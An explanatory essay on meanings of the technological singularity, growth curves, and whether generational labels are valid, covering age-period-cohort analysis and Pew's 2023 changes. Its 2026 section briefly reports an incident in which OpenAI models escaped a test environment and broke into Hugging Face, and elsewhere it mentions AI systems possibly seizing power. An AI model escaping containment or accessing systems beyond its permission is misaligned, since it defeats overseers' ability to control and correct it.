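# The technological singularity as a model of social change, and why it would undo generational categories

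## What do "singularity" and "generation" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast and far-reaching that earlier patterns of human life no longer hold. Generational categories such as Millennial or Gen Z depend on change being fast enough that people born in 1990 grow up in a different world from people born in 1950, but slow enough that people born in 1990 and 1995 grow up in much the same one. Change in a singularity would be much faster than that, so it seems that these categories would stop being useful. Whether this conclusion holds depends a good deal on what "singularity" and "generation" mean, and both words have several senses.

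### Where the word "singularity" comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957. In an obituary titled *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in "the mode of human life". These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam gives the idea one sentence and doesn't mention a date, a mechanism or thinking machines. He was also paraphrasing, so it is unclear how much of the wording was von Neumann's.

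The role of machines in the idea of a singularity comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The usual term now is superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good called the resulting runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

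Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined the two ideas. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do the same, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

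Most people who know the word today know it from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected it to alter everything from business models to the human life cycle, including death. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) defines it as a particular event, the merging of people with AI, in which virtual neurons in the cloud extend the brain and give it millions of times its natural computing power. He still dates it to around 2045. But the earlier definition is about how fast the conditions of life change and the later one is about what happens to human minds, so someone could believe either without the other.

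### Different ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought in a post on the institute's blog (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a strong version.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, and forecasters can use them to date future inventions fairly precisely.
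- **The event horizon.** Minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about it, just as nobody can say where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing chess at Deep Blue's level.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Minds that improve minds close a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races up to superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

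The core claims support one another, Yudkowsky argued, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI in order to describe the year 2099. That person is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress keeps its old pace when the intelligence-explosion school expects it to speed up enormously. (Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word, though Ulam's obituary is decades older.)

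People often mix different senses of "singularity". The question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 book, first describes machines redesigning themselves in an ever quicker cycle. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The page then describes technical progress becoming too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and a few lines later it describes the singularity as a horizon that people find hard to see past. The confusion matters now that people in the industry say the singularity is already here. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was in it and described the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That may be a fair use of the word in the accelerating-change sense, but Vinge's sense requires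 much more, because he expected an abrupt break with all previous rules.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank, the Sapience Project, reads the literature more charitably and concludes that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint, since he too thought that the core claims fit together. But one can accept some of these ideas and reject others. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think the next step is more important than earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

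The three ideas of the singularity have very different implications for generations. The event horizon idea concerns what people today can foresee, and a future that nobody can describe in advance might still change slowly enough for people to grow up together in it. Accelerating change affects generational categories directly because it is a claim about the pace of change. An intelligence explosion is relevant because it could cause change at that pace.

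### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Claims about the pace of change are claims about the shape of a curve, and people tend to call any curve that bends upward "exponential". If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles, or very nearly doubles, in its first ten years, its later values depend on the kind of growth.

In exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so if the first doubling takes ten years, every later one does too. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. The first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half. Because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, here set at 100.

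| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 13.9 |
| 60 | 64 | – | 39.3 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 91.2 |

The formulas are 2^(*t*/10) for the exponential, 20/(20 − *t*) for the hyperbola and 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−*t*/10)) for the S-curve, where *t* is the year. The curves differ because of feedback, the effect of a quantity's size on its own growth. Doubling the quantity doubles its yearly growth on the exponential and quadruples it on the hyperbola. On the S-curve, yearly growth is proportional to both the quantity's size and the room left under the ceiling.

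Only the hyperbolic curve has a mathematical singularity, a point where the formula has no finite value. Nothing physical can become infinite, so any real process that follows a hyperbola must depart from it before reaching that point. Kurzweil used the hyperbola 1/*x* to explain mathematical singularities, but the growth he predicts is exponential and, as he says, stays finite. He adds that information technology often shows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. Doubling times then shrink, as they do on a hyperbola, but not quickly enough for growth to become infinite at a finite date.

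An exponential curve has no special moment either. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable, but redrawing the chart at another scale moves the knee. After the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million to 20 million, the same doubling, and the consequences were far greater. This seems right to me about the internet, and it means that the singularity depends on society rather than on the shape of the curve. It comes when change is too fast for people to follow.

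Kurzweil also said there that his metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, with no infinity involved, and Eden traces the term to black holes rather than to mathematics. That origin is doubtful for von Neumann and Ulam, because "essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting events as "a sort of analytic continuation", a term from the same branch of mathematics. If they meant the phrase technically, it suggests a loss of all settled behaviour, which is quite different from a line shooting upward.

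The main difficulty in arguing from past trends is that an exponential and an S-curve look almost the same early on. In year 20 of the table, the exponential is at 4 and the S-curve at 3.9, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, even used "singularity" to mean the inflection point of an S-curve, when technology develops fastest and is about to slow down. In the table, that point falls around year 66. Vinge also described a levelling-off, but as the sign that he was wrong. He wrote that if nobody could automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance would flatten in the early 2000s, and people would have a golden age that was also an end of progress.

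### What people mean by a generation

In a family line, a generation is the step from parents to children. Its length is the average age at which people have children, between 20 and 35 years in most societies. Kurzweil uses the word in this sense, as a rough unit of time, when he calls the forty years from 2005 to 2045 "two full generations". Generations of this kind continue for as long as people have children, regardless of social change.

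A birth cohort is all the people born in a given span of years. Everyone born in 1953 belongs to the 1953 cohort, whether or not they have anything else in common, so birth cohorts would still exist however fast society changed.

A social generation is a birth cohort whose members share an outlook because they experienced the same events and conditions when young. The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the idea its classic form in the 1920s. It assumes that people form a lasting outlook in their formative years, roughly the late teens and early twenties. The pace of change matters here because the members of a social generation need shared conditions that differ from those of the people before them. The inference about the singularity therefore concerns social generations, which a singularity could end while families and birth cohorts went on as before.

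Generational labels are popular names for fixed bands of birth years. Writers differ by a few years on the boundaries, but these are common in American usage:

| Label | Birth years | Turned or turn 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation | 1928–1945 | 1946–1963 |
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 1964–1982 |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | 1983–1998 |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 1999–2014 |
| Generation Z | 1997–2012 | 2015–2030 |

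Generation Alpha follows, with a start somewhere between 2010 and 2013 and no agreed end. Anyone who uses a label to explain behaviour assumes that the people born in the label's range of years also form a social generation. This is a substantial assumption, because it groups a person born in December 1996 with people born in 1981 but not with people born a month later.

### Age, period and cohort effects

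Suppose a pollster finds in 2026 that people of 25 dislike answering the telephone much more than people of 65 do. This might be an age effect, a difference due to how old people are. Perhaps 25-year-olds have always been nervous of calls from strangers and lose the nervousness after some years of dealing with banks and landlords. Or it might be a Gen Z trait, which would make it a cohort effect, a difference due to when people were born. In that case, those who learned to socialise by text message will still dislike answering the phone when they are 65.

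A period effect is a difference due to what year it is. If messaging apps made people of every age less willing to take calls between 2006 and 2026, that would be a period effect. It would explain why 65-year-olds answer less often than 65-year-olds did in 2006, but not why they differ from 25-year-olds today. A single poll cannot separate age from cohort. The pollster would have to ask again in 2046, when the 25-year-olds are 45, and compare them with the people who were 45 in 2026, allowing for any period effects in between.

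A generational label is useful if it predicts something that age and date, taken separately, do not. Age and date together determine the year of birth, and therefore the label. Someone who is 25 in 2026 was born in 2000 or 2001 and belongs to Gen Z. So the label has to improve on a prediction that combines what is typical of 25-year-olds at any date with what is typical of people of any age in 2026.

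A label can fail this test even when cohort effects are real. If dislike of the telephone rises a little with each birth year, a person's birth year predicts it better than the label does, and the cutoff between 1996 and 1997 is arbitrary.

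## How fast and how complete a change does the singularity idea claim?

How much a singularity would upset generational categories depends on how fast it would change the world and how much of life it would affect. Writers on the singularity claim that the change would be both very fast and very far-reaching.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Vinge expected the next century to bring developments that people had thought might take "a million years", if they came at all. These figures weren't measurements, but taken literally they imply a speed-up of 10,000 times. He explained that science fiction writers used to set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable much sooner. He expected the transition to take far less than a century. He wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after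 the first superhuman mind appeared, and the only comparison he could offer was the rise of humankind.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress around the year 2000. He thought this rate was doubling every decade, which would make it twice the 2000 rate by 2010, four times by 2020 and 1,024 times by 2100. Readers can use this rule to check his total, but the result depends on how they count within each decade, because the rate doubles between the start and the end.

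| Pace used for each decade | Years of progress, 2000–2100 | Calendar years until the first 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at the start | 10,230 | about 34 |
| Smoothly rising pace | about 14,800 | about 30 |
| Pace at the end | 20,460 | 25 |

The first row is the sum 10 + 20 + 40 + … + 5,120, and the last is the sum 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240. The middle row is the integral of 2^(*t*/10) over a hundred years, which equals (10/ln 2) × 1,023.

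Kurzweil seems to have calculated each decade's progress from the pace at its end. That method comes closest to 20,000 years of progress, and it also produces another figure in the essay, a century of progress in 25 calendar years. The first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40. But the method overstates the total, because the pace reaches its final value only at the end of each decade. Smooth doubling gives a total more than a quarter lower.

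This error matters much less than the doubling time. If the pace doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, smooth growth would bring only about 900 years of progress by 2100. Kurzweil thought the doubling time was shrinking, which would push the total well above 20,000 years. His estimate therefore depends almost entirely on his reading of past trends, which critics dispute.

The century's progress would also be spread unevenly, with half of it falling in the 2090s. In 2045, the year for which Kurzweil predicts the singularity, the pace under this rule would be about 23 times that of 2000, so the world would make as much progress in sixteen days as it made in all of 2000. By 2100 that would take less than nine hours. Kurzweil also imagined scientists who are a million times more intelligent than people and think a million times faster, and said they would make a century of progress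 in an hour. Their speed alone would account for that, because a million hours is about 114 years.

### A century in a decade

More recent claims cover a shorter period. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could bring a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar claim about technology in general. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years, mainly because the research effort of AI systems is growing so much faster than that of people.

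One thought experiment compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect everything to speed up tenfold. People would still think and learn at their old pace, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. In their second picture, the technological change of 1925 to 2025 still takes a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Research would also speed up unevenly. Mathematics and computer science, where much of the work is reasoning or simulation, would speed up more than drug development, which depends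 on slow experiments.

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) contains what may be the fastest of these claims. He considered what would follow if AI let people do a decade's worth of research in a year, a tenfold speed-up, or in a month, a 120-fold speed-up (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity*, 2025). He presented this as a hypothetical and applied it only to research. The change would be gentle in how people experienced it. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, and he expected people to treat each new ability as routine soon after it appeared.

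A tenfold speed-up is large even by Kurzweil's standards, although these claims look modest beside his figure of 20,000 years of progress. He has the pace of change doubling every decade, which makes the pace in 2045 only four times that of 2025. His total is so large because he continues the doubling until 2100.

The units differ too, since MacAskill and Moorhouse measure progress in years at roughly the pace of the past century, while Kurzweil measures it in years at the pace of 2000. He thought the whole twentieth century had brought only about 25 years of progress at the 2000 pace. How large an acceleration "a twentieth century's worth of progress in a decade" describes therefore depends on what the speaker believes about past progress. It means two and a half times the pace of 2000 if Kurzweil's estimate is right, and ten times if progress was steady throughout the century.

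### Which parts of life would change?

These numbers don't measure how the progress would affect people's lives. Vinge, Kurzweil, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Altman all expect very wide change, but they differ on how far it would go and what would remain.

| | Work and science | Bodies and minds | Politics and who decides | What would stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Machines take ever higher-level jobs, and superhuman minds drive progress | Immortality is possible, and minds can copy and merge parts of themselves | Superhuman minds, which would not be people's tools | Much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory |
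| Kurzweil | Economic life changes along with everything else | People merge with machines, and most experience becomes virtual | Technology gets out of the control of unenhanced people | A civilisation that is still human, in a wider sense of the word |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI does research, and most people could become very rich | Healthy lives could become much longer | AI systems, or whoever controls them, might seize power | The speed of human thought and of many institutions |
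| Altman | Whole classes of jobs disappear, and discoveries come much faster | Brains may connect directly to computers | People remain in control while the change begins | Family love, games and swimming in lakes |

Vinge describes the most extreme change. He was intimidated even by his best case, in which people become their own superhuman successors. A mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and it might eventually have little in common with the person it began as. He also thought human extinction was possible. He argued that governments could not prevent any of this by banning the technology, because its military and economic advantages were so great that someone else would build it.

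But Vinge and Kurzweil left room for people who chose not to change. Vinge hoped machines would treat them kindly and perhaps even let them feel like masters. Kurzweil thought superhuman intelligences would appear to such people as servants, and that meeting their wishes would take only a trivial part of the machines' power. So even the strongest versions of the idea don't require everyone to change, although unchanged people would live in a world run by other minds.

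heise online's *Altman* reports that Sam Altman is confident that in 2030 people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Fiona Jackson's *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (2025) reports that Altman's essay also predicted the loss of whole classes of jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when the default outcome was clearly the opposite.

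Even if Altman is right that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, we would learn little about generations from this, because people did both in 1950 and in 2000. If Baby Boomers and Millennials differ, it is because of things like schooling, work, media and politics, which Altman expects to change.

### Speed, reach and predictability are separate claims

The speed of a change does not determine how much of life it affects. The spread of farming eventually altered what people ate, where they lived, how they worked and who ruled them, but it took thousands of years, so in most places a person would have noticed little of it in one lifetime.

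Mathematics in 2026 may be an example of fast change with a narrow reach. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said that an OpenAI system had solved about 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within days. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* (2026), he added that mathematicians regard their subject as over in its present form. Even if this is true, a fifteen-year-old's home, friends and town could have stayed much the same that week. Russell worried that the same would happen next in physics, chemistry and drug discovery, and then in work generally. That may well happen, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

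A change's predictability is separate from its speed and completeness. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day three months from now, though it will probably be ordinary. Kurzweil, in 2001, expected a singularity to transform every sphere of life very quickly, but he thought people could already make meaningful statements about what came afterwards, and he made many. Vinge agreed with him about speed and reach but was far more doubtful about prediction.

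Because these claims are separate, a trend that supports one of them may not support the others. If computer chips double in power every two years, that shows fast change in one technology, but it doesn't show that chips will change how people marry or vote. For generational categories to fail as the singularity argument suggests, change would have to be fast in the parts of life that make one generation's youth different from another's, but it wouldn't have to be unpredictable.

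### What did people mean in 2026 when they said it had begun?

The heads of several AI companies described the singularity in 2026 as present or close. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the current progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. Shivam (2026), in *AI singularity explained*, compared this with later statements by Elon Musk and Altman and concluded that the three used the word for different positions.

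Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July in reply to a list of recent events in AI. *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点* (2026), a Chinese report from 华尔街见闻, reproduces the list. One item was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had stood for 87 years. Another was an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk didn't define the singularity or explain why these events amounted to one.

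Three days later, Altman made his own declaration, which described a much more gradual change. According to the same Chinese report, he described steady progress without an explosion, with scientists already two or three times as productive as before. He also estimated that AI could already automate about 30 to 40% of the work people now do, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026). If these second-hand figures are accurate, Altman was describing much less change than his own essay did. Doubling or tripling scientists' output is far short of doing a decade of research in a year, and by his estimate AI still can't automate most work. His remark makes most sense as a claim that a long process has started.

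Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. According to Shivam, Russell pointed out that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong reply if the singularity means an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, saw only the "first stirrings" of one, because current systems do not keep learning as they work. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gave a similar reason for answering no. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that rapid progress is not the singularity.

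Others focused more on control. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group said that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. But James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman because he thought the incident showed that AI had already slipped from human control.

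Bostrom also suggested that it might be impossible to know when the crossing happens. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller passes the point of no return while everything still seems the same. This could be true of losing control, because people might lose the power to turn back before they noticed. It is less plausible for a singularity that changes how everyone lives, because people would notice if their working lives, families and governments stopped following any familiar pattern.

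Musk returned to the subject on 22 November, when he announced that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had said that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots cannot match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. The same month, Russell still put human-level AI one to four years away. LeCun's examples are strong evidence against the claim that the change has already reached all of life, because so much of what people do every day is physical, but they don't show that progress in mathematics is slow.

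## How useful are generational categories today?

A singularity can make generational categories useless only if they are useful now, and many researchers doubt that the popular ones are. In 2023 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation whose birth-year bands many others copy, told its audience to expect little new research comparing generations. The doubts concern where the lines between generations fall and whether anyone can tell a generational difference from a difference of age or date.

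### Why more polls don't settle the matter

Asking the telephone question again years later seems the obvious way to tell an age effect from a cohort effect, but it often fails. Suppose a pollster has asked three times, twenty years apart, and found these invented percentages of people who dislike answering the phone:

| Age | 1986 | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 45 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
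| 65 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

An age effect and a cohort effect explain the 2026 column equally well. People's dislike of the phone may fall by ten points for every twenty years they age, or each group born twenty years later may dislike it ten points more.

The earlier columns fit a cohort effect, but they fit an age effect combined with a period effect equally well. People born in 1961 were 25 in 1986, 45 in 2006 and 65 in 2026, and 30% of them disliked the phone each time, which suggests that age made no difference. But perhaps the share who dislike the phone falls by ten points as people age twenty years, while new technology raises it by ten points for everybody over the same period. The two changes cancel out for any group as it ages, so this explanation produces the same table. A mixture of all three effects can also produce it.

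| Explanation | Per 20 years of age | Per 20 calendar years | Per 20 years later birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort only | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Age and period | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| All three | −5 | +5 | +5 |

This is the identification problem, and it arises because birth year equals the current year minus age. A straight-line model predicts that the outcome is a constant plus *aA* + *pP* + *cC*, where *A*, *P* and *C* are age, period and cohort, and *a*, *p* and *c* are their slopes. Adding any number *s* to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* changes the prediction by *s*(*A* − *P* + *C*), which is always zero because *C* = *P* − *A*. Since *s* can be any number, infinitely many sets of slopes fit the data equally well, as *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the same equation holds for every new respondent.

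The data do determine two sums. One is *a* + *p*, the change in a group of people as they grow older, which is zero in the telephone example. The other is *c* + *p*, the difference between people of a given age and those who were that age twenty years earlier, which is ten points. A researcher who knows any one of the three slopes can calculate the other two from these sums, but has to get the first from outside the data.

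If the technology stops spreading in 2026, the cohort explanation implies that 50% of people born in 2001 will still dislike the phone at 45, compared with 40% under the age-and-period explanation.

Only the straight-line parts of the effects get mixed up in this way. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) points out that researchers can estimate bends and other departures from a straight line without extra assumptions. Pew Research Center's *Age and generations* gives a possible example. Americans who turned 18 while Nixon was president tended to vote more Democratic than people slightly older or younger. A steady trend across birth years couldn't produce that hump. So the identification problem can hide a gradual drift from one birth year to the next, but given enough data it shouldn't hide the sharp boundaries that generational labels imply.

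A more basic objection is to the assumption that age, period and cohort effects are separate and add up, which *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) calls a conceptual error. A recession, for instance, is a period event, but it may do lasting harm to 22-year-olds looking for a first job and hardly affect 50-year-olds. The cohort effect is then the difference in how the same event affects people of different ages. This seems to me closer to what people mean by a generation.

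### Studies that add an assumption

The data can't determine the missing slope, so researchers have to make an assumption. Some assume that two neighbouring age groups don't differ. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of falling fertility in Puerto Rico, warns that such assumptions change the results and should come from theory. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* reviewed a literature of hundreds or even thousands of articles and found little agreement on the right method. It outlines a more cautious approach of making a weaker assumption and reporting the full range of answers it allows.

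Peng and Bauldry (2025), in *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, applied this approach to the time Americans spend alone outside work, using one-day diaries from 240,576 people aged 15 to 79, covering 2003 to 2022. Even this much data did not settle the question. For women, the diaries were equally compatible with straight-line period and cohort effects that were both practically zero and with substantial straight-line effects of age, period and cohort.

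To narrow the range, Peng and Bauldry assumed that people spend the least time alone at about 35, as earlier research suggests. Their middle estimates of the period effect then rose from 272 minutes a day in 2003 to 314 in 2022 for women, and from 273 to 298 for men. The rise probably sped up in the mid-2010s, which fits the spread of smartphones. Age made a bigger difference, with women spending 244 minutes alone at about 35 and 404 at 79. The cohort effect was highest for the people born earliest, who did not grow up with smartphones. Peng and Bauldry found some evidence of an increase among the youngest cohorts but considered it inconclusive.

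Other recent studies make different assumptions. *Not Your Mama's Ideology (But Close)* assumed that age itself has no effect on how closely people's political beliefs line up, and found modest generational differences in postcommunist Europe. *A New Normal* examined Americans' reports of adverse childhood experiences and, under its own assumptions, found that people born between 1955 and 1979 had scores about 50% higher than people born before 1930. This may be a real cohort effect, but it doesn't follow the generational labels, since the estimates for the last Baby Boomers (born 1960–1964) and the first members of Generation X (born 1965–1969) are almost identical.

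### The case against the labels

Philip Cohen, a sociologist at the University of Maryland, organised the best-known protest against generational labels. In his 2021 *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels*, he asked Pew to stop using them, and more than 330 sociologists and demographers eventually agreed. He complained that Pew's bands, from the Silent Generation to Generation Z, were 18, 19, 16, 16 and 16 years long for no scientific reason. Only the Baby Boom was a distinct demographic event. The word "generation" is also easily confused with its family sense of parents and children, and the bands had become shorter while the age gap between parents and children had grown.

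Cohen also objected to the labels' effects on research and public debate. People take them for official categories and attach a character to each one, then argue about whether the stereotype fits. Most of the surveys behind these arguments were taken at a single date, so they aren't cohort research. He thought researchers should use single birth years, decades or other equal spans unless there was evidence for a better grouping on a particular topic.

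Cohen pointed out in the newspaper article *Bye, boomers; and millennials and Gen X and Z* that generational labels put the tennis players Venus and Serena Williams, born in 1980 and 1981, in different generations, while Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, born in 1946 and 1964, are both Baby Boomers. These cases are a weak objection, because any division by birth year produces odd cases at the edges. Cohen's evidence of differences within a generation is stronger, because an average for the whole generation hides them. Among American Baby Boomer men, 42% of those born in the late 1940s served in the military, compared with 12% of those born in the early 1960s, who came of age after the Vietnam War.

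He also tested the labels against survey data in a blog post that The Good Men Project republished. He took about 5,500 people from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and combined their views on topics such as public spending, women's roles and religion into one scale. He then predicted their scores from their age, sex, race, region, education and some measure of when they were born.

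| How the model treats birth year | Share of variation explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|
| Pew's generations | 13.93% |
| One straight line | 14.00% |
| Groups that a clustering program found | 14.23% |
| Decades of birth | 14.24% |
| Every year separately | 14.86% |

Pew's generations came last, but the gap between worst and best is less than one percentage point, so anyone who used the labels for this purpose would lose little. The test counts more against the idea that the boundaries are meaningful. Pew's bands did no better than a straight line, as they should have if a new kind of person had begun to appear in 1965 or 1981.

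Many people don't recognise themselves in the labels either. For *Most Millennials Resist the ‘Millennial’ Label* (2015), Pew Research Center showed 3,147 American adults a list of generations and let them choose as many as they liked.

| Label and age in 2015 | Chose their own label | Most common other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation, 70–87 | 18% | Baby Boom and Greatest Generation, 34% each |
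| Baby Boomers, 51–69 | 79% | Generation X and Silent Generation, 5% each |
| Generation X, 35–50 | 58% | Baby Boom, 15% |
| Millennials, 18–34 | 40% | Generation X, 33% |

Among Millennials aged 27 to 34, 43% chose Generation X and 35% chose Millennial. Cohen claimed in his letter that Pew's research shows most Americans can't identify their generation. If he meant this survey, he overstated it, because majorities of Baby Boomers and Generation X chose the expected label. People may also share a generation's outlook without identifying with its label, since someone with typical Millennial attitudes might dislike the word.

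In the same survey, 83% of the Silent Generation called their own generation hard-working, but only 36% of Millennials did. Such poll results can easily mislead. Pew warned that some of these differences might come from age and stage of life, since older people might describe their generation more favourably in any era.

Many claims about generations at work rest on comparisons like this. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, examined these claims at the request of a U.S. Army research institute. Their report, *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (2020), reviewed hundreds of articles. Most relied on surveys taken at one date, of whichever workers were easiest to reach. The few better-designed studies found little evidence that generations want different things from work. They instead found large period effects,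 meaning that workers of all ages had changed together. The report concluded that dividing workers into generations has little scientific support and doesn't help employers manage them.

This is strong evidence against much of the advice that consultants sell, but the committee looked only at work. Generations might differ in their politics or family life and still want the same things from a job. The better studies also had to separate the three effects, and Peng and Bauldry note that every attempt to do this relies on untestable assumptions. The finding of large period effects and small cohort effects is therefore less certain than it sounds.

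### What Pew changed

Pew spent a year reviewing its methods and consulting experts, including its critics, before it announced new rules in May 2023. It will compare generations only when it has data on them at the same stage of life. A study of Gen Z, for example, would compare today's young adults with the young adults of an earlier decade. Pew can't use most of its own older polls for this, because it did them by telephone and now surveys people online, and its tests showed that people answer many questions differently depending on the method.

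Pew will also try to control for other differences between the groups, such as race and ethnicity, because younger Americans are more diverse, which may explain some of their views. It won't use the standard labels by default, and might instead group people by decade of birth, by their age during an event such as the pandemic, or by the first presidential election in which they could vote.

Pew did not fully retire generational categories, despite the phrase "retiring the whole concept" in the headline of Prakash (2023), *Pew Research Center is tired of blaming Gen Z and millennials*. Kim Parker, Pew's director of social trends research, told Prakash that the generational bands were "not scientifically based at all", but that Pew stood by all its earlier work. *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis*, Pew's guide to testing for generational effects, found that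 generation is an important factor in predicting whether young people are married. Cohen welcomed the guide but complained, in The Good Men Project's *Pew takes welcome steps to wean off fake generations*, that it tested only the standard bands. There may well be a cohort effect on marriage, but testing only those bands can't show that 1981 or 1997 is the right place to divide generations.

### The case for keeping them

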